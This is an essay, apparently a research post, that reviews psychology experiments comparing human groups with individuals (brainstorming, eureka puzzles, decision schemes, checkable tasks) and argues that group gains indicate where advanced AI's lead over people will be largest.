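# What superhuman group performance suggests about the capability profile of advanced AI

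## The argument from human groups to advanced AI

Groups often do better than individuals at mental tasks. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any of its doctors could, and the average of many people's guesses at a weight is usually closer than a single guess. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since at least the 1920s, and the size of the advantage varies a good deal with the task. This variation may be evidence about AI, because a group and an advanced AI system are both, loosely speaking, thinkers with more thinking power than one person. If the comparison holds, AI's lead over people should be largest on the tasks where groups gain most, and may stay small where groups gain little.

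### Capacity and the capability profile

Capacity is the amount of thinking available for a task. It grows with more thinkers, more time or better thinkers. For example, an audit firm can put ten accountants on a set of books instead of one, give one accountant ten weeks instead of one, or hire a better accountant. These ways of adding capacity may not be equally useful, and for some jobs one of them doesn't help.

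AI developers can add capacity on a scale that no employer can match. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute, which is computing power with better algorithms counted as extra machines, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. If that growth lasted another decade, then for every copy of an AI system they run today, developers could run more copies than there are people alive. Even with no growth in spending, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. Extra compute also lets AI systems read and think faster and hold more in working memory, and it lets operators copy them with everything they have learned. It therefore matters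 which tasks the added capacity will improve.

A capability profile records how well a system does on each kind of task, compared with people. The profile is uneven, or "jagged" as writers on AI often say, when the system's lead varies greatly between tasks. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The model scored 13.2 on a fifteen-question mathematics competition for strong American school students, where the human average was 6.24. It scored 41% on a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few small coloured grids, where people averaged 64.2%. The model was therefore 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, in roughly the top 3%, and 1.02 below it in the puzzles, in roughly the bottom 16%. The mathematics contestants were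 a select group, so if anything the figures understate the gap.

The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it in the puzzles. The weakness in the puzzles had disappeared within one generation, while the lead in mathematics had hardly grown. The mathematics lead was limited partly because the test had only fifteen points, so even a perfect score would have been 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A test on which people can get nearly full marks cannot measure a large lead, however capable the system.

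Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but stronger ones have been uneven too. A few days after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major open problems, the Fields Medalist mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI is so much faster than people that if it were also better at every part of mathematics, there would have been a flood of results. Gowers expected the picture to change quickly. In October the blogger dynomight (2026) reported in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI often did in minutes what used to take hours, but raised the blogger's own output by only about half because it was still bad at other steps of the work.

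One explanation for this unevenness is how companies train their models, rather than the models' capacity. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) described training by reinforcement learning, in which a model works through thousands of problems and learns which methods succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, and less well in creative writing or philosophy. If this fully explained the unevenness, we could forecast the capability profile from which tasks companies can grade. Evidence from human groups would then be useful only where it predicted something that the grading explanation does not.

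The capability profile also depends on which people AI is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing AI systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting what share of a representative sample of adults each system outperforms. Genewein and colleagues instead set the threshold for superintelligence at the performance of a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A system that beats the best individual nearly meets that threshold on tasks where groups gain little over individuals, but may fall far short of it where they gain a lot.

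### Why groups might do better, and some early evidence

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the likely course of advanced AI, made an early comparison between such AI and human groups. Its *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) treated human groups and institutions as existing examples of intelligences that outperform individuals, and examined how they do it.

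The simplest mechanism is throughput. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, although AI Impacts noted that output seldom rises in proportion to headcount. Specialisation lets people with different skills make things together that none of them could make alone. A member who has learned something can also teach it to the rest with less effort than they would need to work it out. In group problem-solving, members catch one another's mistakes and so spend less time on dead ends. Averaging improves estimates because random errors tend to cancel, and a market can combine what many people know.

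These mechanisms depend on different features of the task. Throughput requires work that can be split into pieces. Catching mistakes helps only if people can recognise a mistake when a colleague points it out, and averaging requires errors that are not all in the same direction. A group has little advantage on a task that meets none of these conditions, so there was reason to expect uneven gains across tasks before anyone measured them.

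AI Impacts then gathered seven studies that had measured group performance directly. In 1924, Gordon found that the average of a group's estimates of a weight beat individual estimates, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. In 1932, Shaw gave simple spatial, logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups succeeded much more often on the problems that anyone solved. Nobody solved the last two, but Shaw observed that the suggestions groups rejected on those problems were mostly wrong, and that someone other than the proposer had usually objected. This is fairly direct evidence for error-catching, because Shaw observed the process and not only the scores.

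Other studies in the collection also found gains for groups, and some hint at where those gains stop. Gurnee (1936) reported that groups learned mazes faster and with fewer false moves than individuals. Taylor and Faust (1952) found that groups beat individuals at a version of Twenty Questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Thorndike (1938) found groups ahead at completing vocabulary items, completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. Perhaps this is because a solver's answer must fit the letters that cross it, so the others can see at once whether it is right, while in a half-built puzzle every choice constrains the rest and no single entry is correct. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting lies than newly assembled groups, and cited earlier work in which newly assembled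 groups did no better than individuals.

The seventh study, by Woolley and colleagues (2010), found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but other researchers have disputed this result. AI Impacts called its survey incomplete and concluded only that groups mostly appeared to outperform individuals. Even that conclusion is too strong, because comparing one person with a group of four reveals little unless we also know how four people would have done working separately.

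The questions at the end of the article are more useful to the present argument than its survey. AI Impacts asked which kinds of task give groups the greatest advantage over individuals, and whether there are measures on which a large organisation cannot be arbitrarily better than one person. It added that an AI might still do much better on such measures, in which case organisations would be a poor guide to what AI can do. It also noted that "written by a committee" is not a compliment, and asked whether there are measures on which large organisations have not even reached the level of one human.

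Groups may gain nothing on a task for several reasons. A later article, AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, gave two reasons why a task may leave little room above human ability. People may already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. In both cases, the groups' failure to gain is good evidence that AI will gain little too. But a committee that writes badly has plenty of room to improve, since good novelists write much better, and its failure may show only that people find it hard to write together.

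Readers of the 2016 article also disagreed about whether large organisations should be compared to superintelligence. One argued that corporations are not superintelligent because outsiders often correctly identify their mistakes. For example, a company's share price may jump when it dismisses a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a mistake, whereas an ordinary player cannot expect to improve on a modern chess program's moves. The reply was that this kind of superiority is relative, and that a corporation can still be a useful example of a powerful agent that people try to constrain. Either way, corporations have uneven capabilities, since a firm can run thousands of shops at once and still make a decision that a sensible outsider can see is bad.

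### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already divided the subject up in a way that matches the sources of capacity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three forms that a superhuman intellect could take:

- A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a software emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
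- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects which together do far better, over a wide range of general tasks, than any thinking system that exists today, whether a person, a machine or an organisation. Today's companies and research fields fall short of this by definition, because they are among the current systems.
- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The difference Bostrom has in mind is like the one between people and other animals, which no amount of extra time would close.

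Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence amount to more time (speed), more thinkers (collective), and better thinkers (quality). He expected each form to suit different tasks, and called the range of tasks it handles well its "direct reach". Collective intelligence does best on problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel, and verify separately. Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same things.

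In *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014), a co-founder of AI Impacts, suggested studying this by drawing curves for each task to show how performance rises as one adds each form of intelligence. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. The curves for speed and for number of people would therefore be very different for this task.

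Grace found little on how much human systems gain from adding people, and the discussion below the notes shows why history is a poor source of evidence. One reader had counted significant advances in four lists of scientific and technical achievements, and estimated that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed the way science is organised, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each experiment in the field had to be far more complicated than the last. The record fits both explanations, because the problems grew harder while the number of scientists rose. A controlled experiment avoids this difficulty by giving the same task to groups and to individuals, which is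 why the argument from groups relies on the psychologists' results.

### The argument

These pieces combine into an argument with three premises:

1. A group has more capacity than its members.
2. Differences in group gain between tasks show which tasks respond to added capacity.
3. Tasks respond in the same way when the added capacity is artificial.

Therefore AI will lead people most on the tasks where groups gain most.

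The conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises, which concern how steeply performance rises with capacity. Whether a system outperforms people also depends on where it starts. Gemini 2.5 Pro began well behind people on visual puzzles, and such a system could gain a lot from extra capacity and still trail them. The argument is therefore safer as a forecast about systems with much more capacity than today's, for which the starting point matters less.

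A group seems clearly to have more capacity than one member, since five people bring five memories and five times the working hours. The main reason for doubt is that they spend some of those hours explaining, waiting and deferring to one another, so they may put much less thought into the task than their number suggests.

A group may gain little on a task because the work is hard to share, and a single mind with the same extra capacity might improve at it a great deal. So when groups of similar people and equal size do well on one task and poorly on another, the difference does not necessarily show how much extra capacity helps with each task.

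The argument from human groups to AI has some support in what makes human groups effective. Genewein and colleagues attribute their effectiveness mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation. AI developers can get parallel work by running more copies of a model. Genewein and colleagues call it "an open research question" whether a group of copies of one model can also get the benefits of diversity.

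## How a group is compared with its members

Experiments on groups use different standards of comparison. "The group beat the individual" can mean that the group did better than a typical person, its own best member, everything its members could have produced separately, or one person given the same total hours. A group can easily meet one of these standards and fail to meet another.

Psychologists compare two kinds of group. An interacting group consists of people who communicate and return one joint answer. A nominal group is the same number of people working separately, whose results the researcher combines afterwards. An interacting group has a weak advantage if it does better than a randomly chosen member of the nominal group, and a strong advantage if it does better than the best member. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) tested groups on 20 tasks and found a weak advantage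 on 19 but a strong advantage on only five.

*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) compares groups with both the average individual and the best of several individuals. Students had to discover which digit each of ten letters stood for. In each trial they proposed a sum such as A + B, learned the answer in letters, and then tested one guess. Students working alone needed 9.67 trials on average, pairs needed 8.87 and trios 6.7, so both sizes of group did better than the average individual. Wiley and Jensen then sorted the solo students into nominal pairs and trios and took the best score from each. The best of three needed 8.5 trials, so the real trios were still well ahead. The best of two needed 8.87, the same as the real pairs, so the pairs' lead over a single student was no larger than one would expect from having two chances of including a good student. Only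 ten trios took part, but they also reasoned differently. A fifth of them wasted a trial on a sum equivalent to an earlier one, compared with more than half of the pairs and of the solo students.

### The Lorge and Solomon formula

For a problem that people either solve or don't, there is a simple way to calculate how well the best member of a nominal group should do. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, set it out for puzzles whose answer is obviously right once someone finds it. Suppose each person solves the problem with probability p. Each person then fails with probability 1 − p, and if n people work independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

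1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. At least one of three people working separately will then solve it 66% of the time, and at least one of six will solve it 88% of the time. If interacting groups of six solve it 60% of the time, they do twice as well as the average person but much worse than six people working separately. Their success rate falls between those of two people working separately (51%) and three (66%). A report that compared the groups only with the average person would make teamwork look very effective.

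The formula holds even if the people in a group differ in ability. If the researcher draws them at random, p is the share of the population who can solve the problem. But the researcher must do the calculation separately for each problem. Suppose that people answer 30% of the questions on a test correctly. If 30% of people can answer each question, six people drawn at random will answer about 88% of the questions between them. If everyone can answer the same 30% of questions and no others, six people will do no better than one. Researchers who test AI agents use the same baseline under the name pass@n, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts is correct.

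### Shaw's puzzles, counted again

Lorge and Solomon used the formula to re-examine Shaw's 1932 experiment, which social scientists often cited as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. AI Impacts also read it this way. Shaw put half of a social psychology class into five groups of four and had the other 21 students work alone. Everyone tried the same three puzzles in the same order. In the first, three married couples must cross a river in a boat that holds three, only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. The second is a similar crossing with missionaries and cannibals, and the third is to move a stack of three discs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

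| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Formula for four people apart | Groups of four that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples | 3 of 21 (14%) | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

On the first and third puzzles the groups did slightly better than the formula predicted. Lorge and Solomon calculated that with only five groups, chance alone would produce a larger gap about four times in ten. The gap on the second puzzle was harder to attribute to chance, but the formula predicts zero there only because none of the 21 individuals happened to solve it. If one student in twenty could solve the puzzle, a third of all samples of 21 would contain no solver, and the formula would predict that 19% of groups of four would succeed. Three successes in five groups would still happen only about one time in twenty, so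 the second puzzle is some evidence that the groups gained from talking.

Shaw had added the three puzzles together, giving the groups 8 successes in 15 attempts (53%) and the individuals 5 in 63 (8%). These totals make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same few groups kept succeeding. Two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none. Three of the five groups solved at least one puzzle, as did five of the 21 individuals. From the individuals' rate, the formula gives four people working apart a 66% chance of solving at least one, compared with 60% for the real groups. The groups stood out in solving several puzzles in a row, which no individual did. Lorge and Solomon thought that groups might be better at carrying over what they learned from one puzzle to the next, and suggested an experiment to test this.

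The formula also changes how much of the groups' success we should credit to error-catching, which was Shaw's explanation. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the couples puzzle wrong, and none of the five groups did. But four students drawn at random would all get that move wrong only about 15% of the time, so if whoever saw the right move simply made it, all five groups would avoid the error nearly half the time. Correcting one another presumably helped too, but even four people working apart are protected from one person's mistake, because the other three may not make it.

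Lorge and Solomon had a second model for cases in which groups did better than the formula predicted. A puzzle may have two stages, and a group can succeed if one member manages the first and another the second. In the couples puzzle, someone must see that the boat should carry just one husband and wife, and the rest is fairly mechanical. Suppose that 15% of students can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A random group of four then has the abilities it needs 61% of the time, close to the 60% that Shaw observed. Lorge and Solomon chose these shares to fit the result, so the match doesn't confirm the model. The model does show that a group can beat its best member without members inspiring one another, as long as different members can do different parts of the problem.

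Marquart repeated Shaw's experiment in 1955 and got similar raw results. But when Marquart combined the individuals into nominal groups, the difference became negligible, with the nominal groups if anything slightly ahead, according to Davis's *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving* (1961). Davis then ran a new experiment with word puzzles, and the nominal groups did significantly better than the real groups on two of the three puzzles.

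Davis also pointed out that the share of people who solve a problem depends on how long the experimenter lets them try, so he compared the whole distribution of solving times. In the model that best fitted his groups, every member took an equal share of the group's time, whether or not that member was making progress. This could plausibly make a group do worse than its members, because someone on the right track has to listen to the ideas of people who aren't.

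### Kinds of task, and process loss

For some tasks, a group's best member is the wrong standard. Four people hauling a weight should move about four times as much as one, so moving slightly more than the strongest of them could alone would be unimpressive. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how members' contributions combine. We can use his classification to work out what a group could achieve if it lost nothing by working together, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck call the group's potential in *Group Performance and Leadership* (2012).

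In an additive task, such as hauling a weight, the group's result is the sum of what its members do, so twice as many equally strong people have twice the potential. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, the group must settle on one proposal, and its potential is that of its best member. The Lorge and Solomon formula covers this case. Each extra person helps less than the one before. If everyone has a 50% chance of solving the puzzle, a third person raises the group's chance from 75% to 87.5%, while a twenty-first adds less than one in a million.

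A conjunctive task requires every member to succeed. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's example is a roped party of climbers who must all get past a difficult overhang. If each climber has a 90% chance, adding climbers lowers the party's chance of success, from 73% with three to 53% with six. The party can recover some of this loss if the task is divisible, meaning members can take on different parts of it. For example, the better climbers can go first and fix ropes for the others.

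In a compensatory task the group averages its members' judgements, as in Gordon's 1924 experiment on estimating weights. According to the lecture notes *Task performance*, the group should do better than most of its members, but not necessarily better than the best one.

Real groups often fall short of their potential, and psychologists call this process loss. Some of it comes from poor coordination. In experiments Ringelmann published in 1913, each person pulled less as the group grew, and later researchers found that this was largely because people failed to pull at the same moment. Some of it comes from reduced effort, because people may slack when nobody can tell what they contributed or when they suspect others are slacking.

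A group can also fail at a problem it has the ability to solve, because it doesn't adopt the right answer one of its members has found. In 1954 Torrance gave a problem to American air force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot had found the solution before the discussion, about one crew in ten failed to adopt it. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it, a third of the crews did.

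Researchers always measure process loss against a calculated potential, which assumes that members perfectly combine what they could do alone. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that this may overestimate what any group could achieve, and so may be unfair to groups.

### Brainstorming

Brainstorming is the best-studied example of process loss. Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised it, wrote in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone, if members aimed for quantity, built on one another's suggestions and did not criticise. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this the next year by giving people twelve minutes to produce ideas, either in groups of four or alone. They pooled the solo lists in fours to form "nominal groups", counting repeated ideas once. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

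Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, found 22 experiments that compared real groups with nominal groups. Nominal groups outperformed real groups in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, relying on a 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas, report that real groups hardly ever produce as many ideas as nominal groups, and that real groups' ideas are no better on average.

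There were three main explanations. Group members might slack off because the experimenter would count only the group's total. They might hold back ideas for fear of what the others would think. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking.

Diehl and Stroebe tested slacking by telling some participants that the experimenters would assess their personal contributions. This helped groups of four a little, raising their output from 24 ideas to 32, but nominal groups also rose, from 65 to 84, and stayed far ahead. Fear of judgement also reduced output. People working alone produced fewer ideas when they believed that judges were listening or that other students would see a recording. But introducing that threat in both settings didn't significantly narrow the gap between groups and individuals.

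The last experiment tested blocking. Diehl and Stroebe couldn't remove turn-taking from a conversation, so they imposed it on people who were alone. Students sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when anyone in their group of four was speaking. Those who could speak only when all the lights were off produced 38 ideas per four people if they could hear one another and 46 if they couldn't, compared with 56 for ordinary groups talking face to face. Students who had the same lights but could ignore them produced 103, and students working alone with no lights produced 106. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the difference between people who had to wait and people who didn't was very large.

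Diehl and Stroebe suggested that waiting to speak hurt group members because people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, and while they wait to say one, they can't develop the next. A shortage of time doesn't fully explain the harm, because the face-to-face groups talked for only 73% of their session. Distraction by others' ideas wasn't the main problem either, since students who heard nothing still did badly if they had to wait. *Why Groups Are Less Effective Than Their Members* (1994), a later review by Stroebe and Diehl, covers ways of reducing the problem. Even the most successful had only brought group members back to the level they would have reached alone.

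The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, people thought of ways to categorize foods, and interacting groups had 1.6 times as many ideas as the best member of a nominal group. By the definition above, that is a strong advantage. But the groups had three or six members, and for an additive task the fair comparison is with the combined lists of all the nominal group's members. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a group outperforms a single contributor but may not justify the effort of getting people together.

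### What the baselines measure about capacity

To draw conclusions about AI from group performance, we need to know how much better people do on a task when more thinking goes into it. Most of these experiments were designed to test whether talking to one another helps, which is a different question. In one of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, students working alone without judges had between 33 and 63 ideas on average, depending on the topic. In two others, also without judges, nominal groups of four, whose members worked apart, had 82 to 106 ideas and real groups of four had 35 to 56. The topics differed between the experiments, so the comparison is rough, but four people working apart had about twice as many ideas as one person, while four people talking had about as many as one. Generating ideas does seem to benefit from extra capacity, which a comparison of real and nominal groups alone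 wouldn't show. People lose most of that benefit by taking turns to speak, but copies of an AI system that write down their ideas at the same time don't need to take turns.

A weak advantage is therefore modest evidence that capacity helps, but it doesn't show whether the group thought better together or just had more chances of including someone who could do the task. A strong advantage is better evidence that interaction adds something. Capacity may still help a group that doesn't show one, because the baseline rises with the number of people. In the example with p = 0.3, the best of six solves the problem 88% of the time, so a group that only matches this still does much better than one person.

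Some researchers instead counted the hours that people spent. Davis cites a 1940 study by Husband in which pairs solved word puzzles and arithmetic problems faster than individuals, but saved at most a third of the time. They needed to save half to justify the second person. In Taylor and Faust's Twenty Questions experiment, individuals also used fewer person-hours per solution than groups. Person-hours are the right measure for an employer who pays by the hour, but they are less relevant to what a system could achieve if capacity became very cheap, because a second worker who adds only a little still improves the result.

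All of these comparisons add people of roughly the same ability, which limits what we can learn from them about better thinkers. If one person in a thousand can solve a problem, about 700 people working apart have an even chance of including a solver. If nobody can solve it alone, the formula gives zero for any number of people. An interacting group might still solve it by dividing it into stages, as in Lorge and Solomon's second model, but only if every stage has a member who can solve it. Otherwise, both the interacting group and the people working apart will fail, and their failure doesn't tell us whether a more able thinker would succeed.

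## Checkable answers and divisible work

A group can fail at a problem that one of its members has solved, as Torrance's air force crews did when they passed over the gunner's answer. Someone has to find the answer and the others have to accept it, which they do more easily if they can see for themselves that it is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin built a scale of tasks around this idea.

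Tasks range from purely intellective ones, in which people can readily demonstrate that a proposed answer is correct, to purely judgemental ones, in which nobody can. The psychologist James Larson (2010) illustrates the two ends with a simple algebra problem and the awards committee of an art show. The committee's members have to decide how much weight to give criteria such as technical difficulty, originality, emotional expression and social relevance. They can settle which painting is best by voting, but a vote cannot make an answer to the algebra problem correct.

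Many tasks fall between these extremes. Larson mentions a puzzle about dividing some milk into two equal portions with as few transfers as possible. Anyone who follows a proposed solution can see that the portions come out equal, but showing that no shorter solution exists is harder.

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) listed four conditions that make an answer checkable, or "demonstrable" in their terminology:

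1. The group agrees on a system of concepts within which it can solve the problem.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem understand the system well enough to recognise a correct answer when someone else proposes it.
4. Members who can solve the problem have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why the answer is right.

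Larson applies these conditions to the area of a circle with radius 5. If everyone agrees on the formula A = πr², and the weaker members can follow the working, then a member who gets 78.5 can convince the rest. If nobody knows the radius, the second condition fails, because the group has one equation with two unknowns.

Whether the conditions are met depends on the group as well as the task. Engineers can check one another's calculus, but people who never studied calculus have to take a solver's word for it. The conditions also leave out status. Torrance's gunners may have had the right answer, time to explain it and colleagues who could follow the explanation, and still been ignored because of their low status.

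A task can also have a correct answer that the group cannot check. The University of Oregon lecture outline *Group Problem Solving* separates tasks with objectively correct answers from those in which experts define the correct answer. In a well-known exercise of the second kind, groups rank the equipment that astronauts should carry after a crash on the Moon, and the organiser compares their ranking with one by NASA specialists. The members cannot check their ranking while they are talking. A group making a forecast also has to wait for events to show whether it was right.

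### From members' answers to the group's answer

Psychologists use "social decision schemes" to describe how groups choose between their members' answers. A scheme is a rule that predicts the group's answer, or the probability of each possible answer, from the members' initial answers. Researchers can calculate how often groups would succeed under each scheme and see which comes closest to the real results. Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976), in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, studied groups that each worked on two intellective tasks.

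Suppose that six people each have a 0.3 chance of knowing the answer to a question, independently of the others. If a single solver can convince everyone else, a scheme that psychologists call "truth wins", the Lorge and Solomon formula gives the group a 0.88 chance of success. If a solver needs the support of a second solver, the group also fails when exactly one member knows the answer. This has a probability of 6 × 0.3 × 0.7^5 = 0.30, so the group's chance falls to 0.58. If the group goes with the majority, at least four of the six must know the answer, and the chance is only 0.07, even though the members know just as much as in the other two cases.

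The same calculation for other group sizes shows how much extra people help under each scheme:

| Members who must know the answer | Group of 3 | Group of 6 | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 88% | 99% |
| Two | 22% | 58% | 91% |
| More than half | 22% | 7% | 4% |

Each person working alone would be right 30% of the time. If the group needs only one correct member, adding people makes it almost certain to succeed. If it needs two, a group of three does worse than one person, but larger groups do much better. If the majority decides, adding people makes the group worse, because most people are wrong and a correct majority becomes less likely as the group grows.

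In that last case, better members would help a lot more than extra ones. If each person had a 60% chance of knowing the answer, a group of six would have a correct majority 54% of the time, and a group of twelve 67%. The figure for six is lower than for one person because an even split counts as a failure. So even if groups don't improve with size on a question they can't check, more capable thinkers might still do better on it.

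Real groups don't follow any of these schemes exactly. In an experiment that Thorndike published in 1938, people answered questions alone and then in groups. Collins's *Group deliberation* reports that when most members had known the correct answer beforehand, the group gave it 79% of the time. Any of the three schemes above would have produced the correct answer every time, so discussion sometimes led groups away from an answer that most of their members already had.

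The reason groups do well on checkable problems is also somewhat uncertain. The usual explanation is that members who have the answer demonstrate it to the others. But Aramovich and Larson (2013) pointed out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few studies had directly observed what group members say to one another, so it was unclear how often this happens. A group would also appear to follow "truth wins" if the others deferred to a confident member who was usually right.

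Some of the best evidence that checking matters comes from problems whose answers are only partly checkable. Larson's example is testing hypotheses against evidence. Suppose a hidden rule picks out certain playing cards, and the four and eight of hearts fit the rule but the six of clubs doesn't. "Even numbers" must be wrong, because the six of clubs is even. But "hearts", "red cards" and "even-numbered red cards" all fit the evidence, and the group can't tell which is right without seeing more cards. The group can therefore show that a hypothesis is wrong, but often can't show that one is right.

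Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, gave problems of this general kind to groups of four and to sets of four people working separately. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that conflicted with the evidence, but only as well as the second best at finding the correct hypothesis. Because the same groups produced both results on the same problems, differences in ability or motivation between groups can't explain the gap. The gap is what we would expect if being able to check an answer helps a group make full use of its best member.

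### Beating the best member

To beat its best member, a group has to combine pieces of an answer from different people, or correct mistakes that each would have made alone. Letters-to-numbers problems, the code-breaking puzzles that Wiley and Jensen used, allow both.

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch, Silver and Boh reported a much larger experiment on these problems, which 760 students solved alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals (Jarrett, *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, 2006). This matches what Wiley and Jensen found with only ten trios.

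The larger groups also proposed more complex sums, which probably explains much of their lead. A sum such as A + B reveals little, but some longer sums reveal a great deal. If the letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, all ten always add up to 45, so asking for their sum shows at once which letters stand for 4 and 5. Few people would think of this, but anyone who can add will see that it works when a colleague suggests it. Each trial calls for a new sum, so a different member can have the good idea each time.

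Groups of four and five did not do measurably better than groups of three. Groups of five beat the best of five individuals, and trios did about as well as groups of five, so trios also did better than five students working separately. Perhaps three students have most of the useful ideas that students tend to have, or perhaps the ideas from additional members only made up for the extra time and trouble of coordinating. Someone with a better method might need far fewer trials, so the plateau does not show that three students had reached the best possible performance.

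Some reports overstated the result. Fischetti's *Scientific American* article *Better Than Individuals* said that groups would probably outperform the same number of people working separately "even if those soloists are the brightest available." The experiment compared groups with the best of a handful of students, so an exceptional student might still have beaten every group.

Groups needed fewer trials to solve letters-to-numbers problems. Groups may also gain by being faster, and this depends on how hard the task is. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had people assign students to rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and some students could not live together or next door to each other. The researchers could make the task harder by changing the number of students, rooms and rules while keeping everything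 else the same.

Groups were as fast as the fastest of the people working separately, and more efficient than the most efficient of them, but only on complex versions of the task. Efficiency means the quality of the solution relative to the time taken. According to the researchers' own Computational Social Science Lab, the groups' solutions got worse as the task grew more complex, but their advantage in speed more than made up for it. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Teams Better Than Individuals at Getting Work Done?* that teams did almost as well on complex tasks as the best individual, but much more quickly. They produced more solutions and explored a wider range of possibilities. In a talk on the same work, Watts said the gains from interaction began to outweigh the losses at an intermediate level of complexity.

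So the groups had a strong advantage in efficiency, but not in the quality of their solutions. The efficiency comparison also doesn't count the extra people's time. A trio that takes as long as the fastest of three individuals uses three times as many working hours as that person.

The room assignment task is partly checkable, like the milk puzzle. Anyone can add up the points for two plans and see which is better, but it is hard to tell whether a plan is the best possible. A group therefore benefits from producing many plans, since it can pick the best of them, but it may not know when to stop looking.

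Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, got the opposite result on the same kind of task. They tested 85 people, mostly students, who worked alone or in groups of three on a video call. On the easy version, with six students to place in four rooms under two rules, groups scored a perfect 1.00 and individuals averaged 0.94. On the hard version, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, groups averaged 0.90 and individuals 0.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

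This is fairly weak evidence against the earlier experiment. There were only seven groups at each level of difficulty, and the statistical tests counted the three members of each group separately, although they had given one joint answer. The researchers did not record how long people took, so they could not test for gains in speed. Individuals' scores were also already so high that groups had little room to do better.

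The groups also worked differently. One member of each trio shared a screen with the other two, and so presumably moved all the students, while group members in the 2021 experiment communicated by text chat. When one person makes every move, group members can't easily try out different parts of the problem at the same time, so extra people may mostly add discussion. Nederhand and colleagues suggested that the other members may have left the work to the person sharing the screen, but they had no data on this.

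### Twenty tasks in one experiment

Laughlin's research alone can't show how much checkability matters, because most of it used tasks whose answers are relatively easy to check. In the textbook *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, Laughlin (2011) concluded that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals, but the book is about tasks with demonstrably correct answers. To find out which features of a task matter, researchers need to compare many tasks under the same conditions.

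Hu and colleagues collected 102 tasks from published experiments and chose 24 features from five older ways of classifying tasks, including Steiner's and Laughlin's. Then 121 online workers, who had passed a test on the features, answered questions about nearly all of them for each task, such as whether members could usefully work on separate parts and whether others would accept a solver's explanation without argument. The researchers averaged the answers to get a score between 0 and 1, so a task could be partly checkable or partly creative. In the resulting map, which the University of Pennsylvania has put online, similar tasks such as recalling images, words and stories lie close together.

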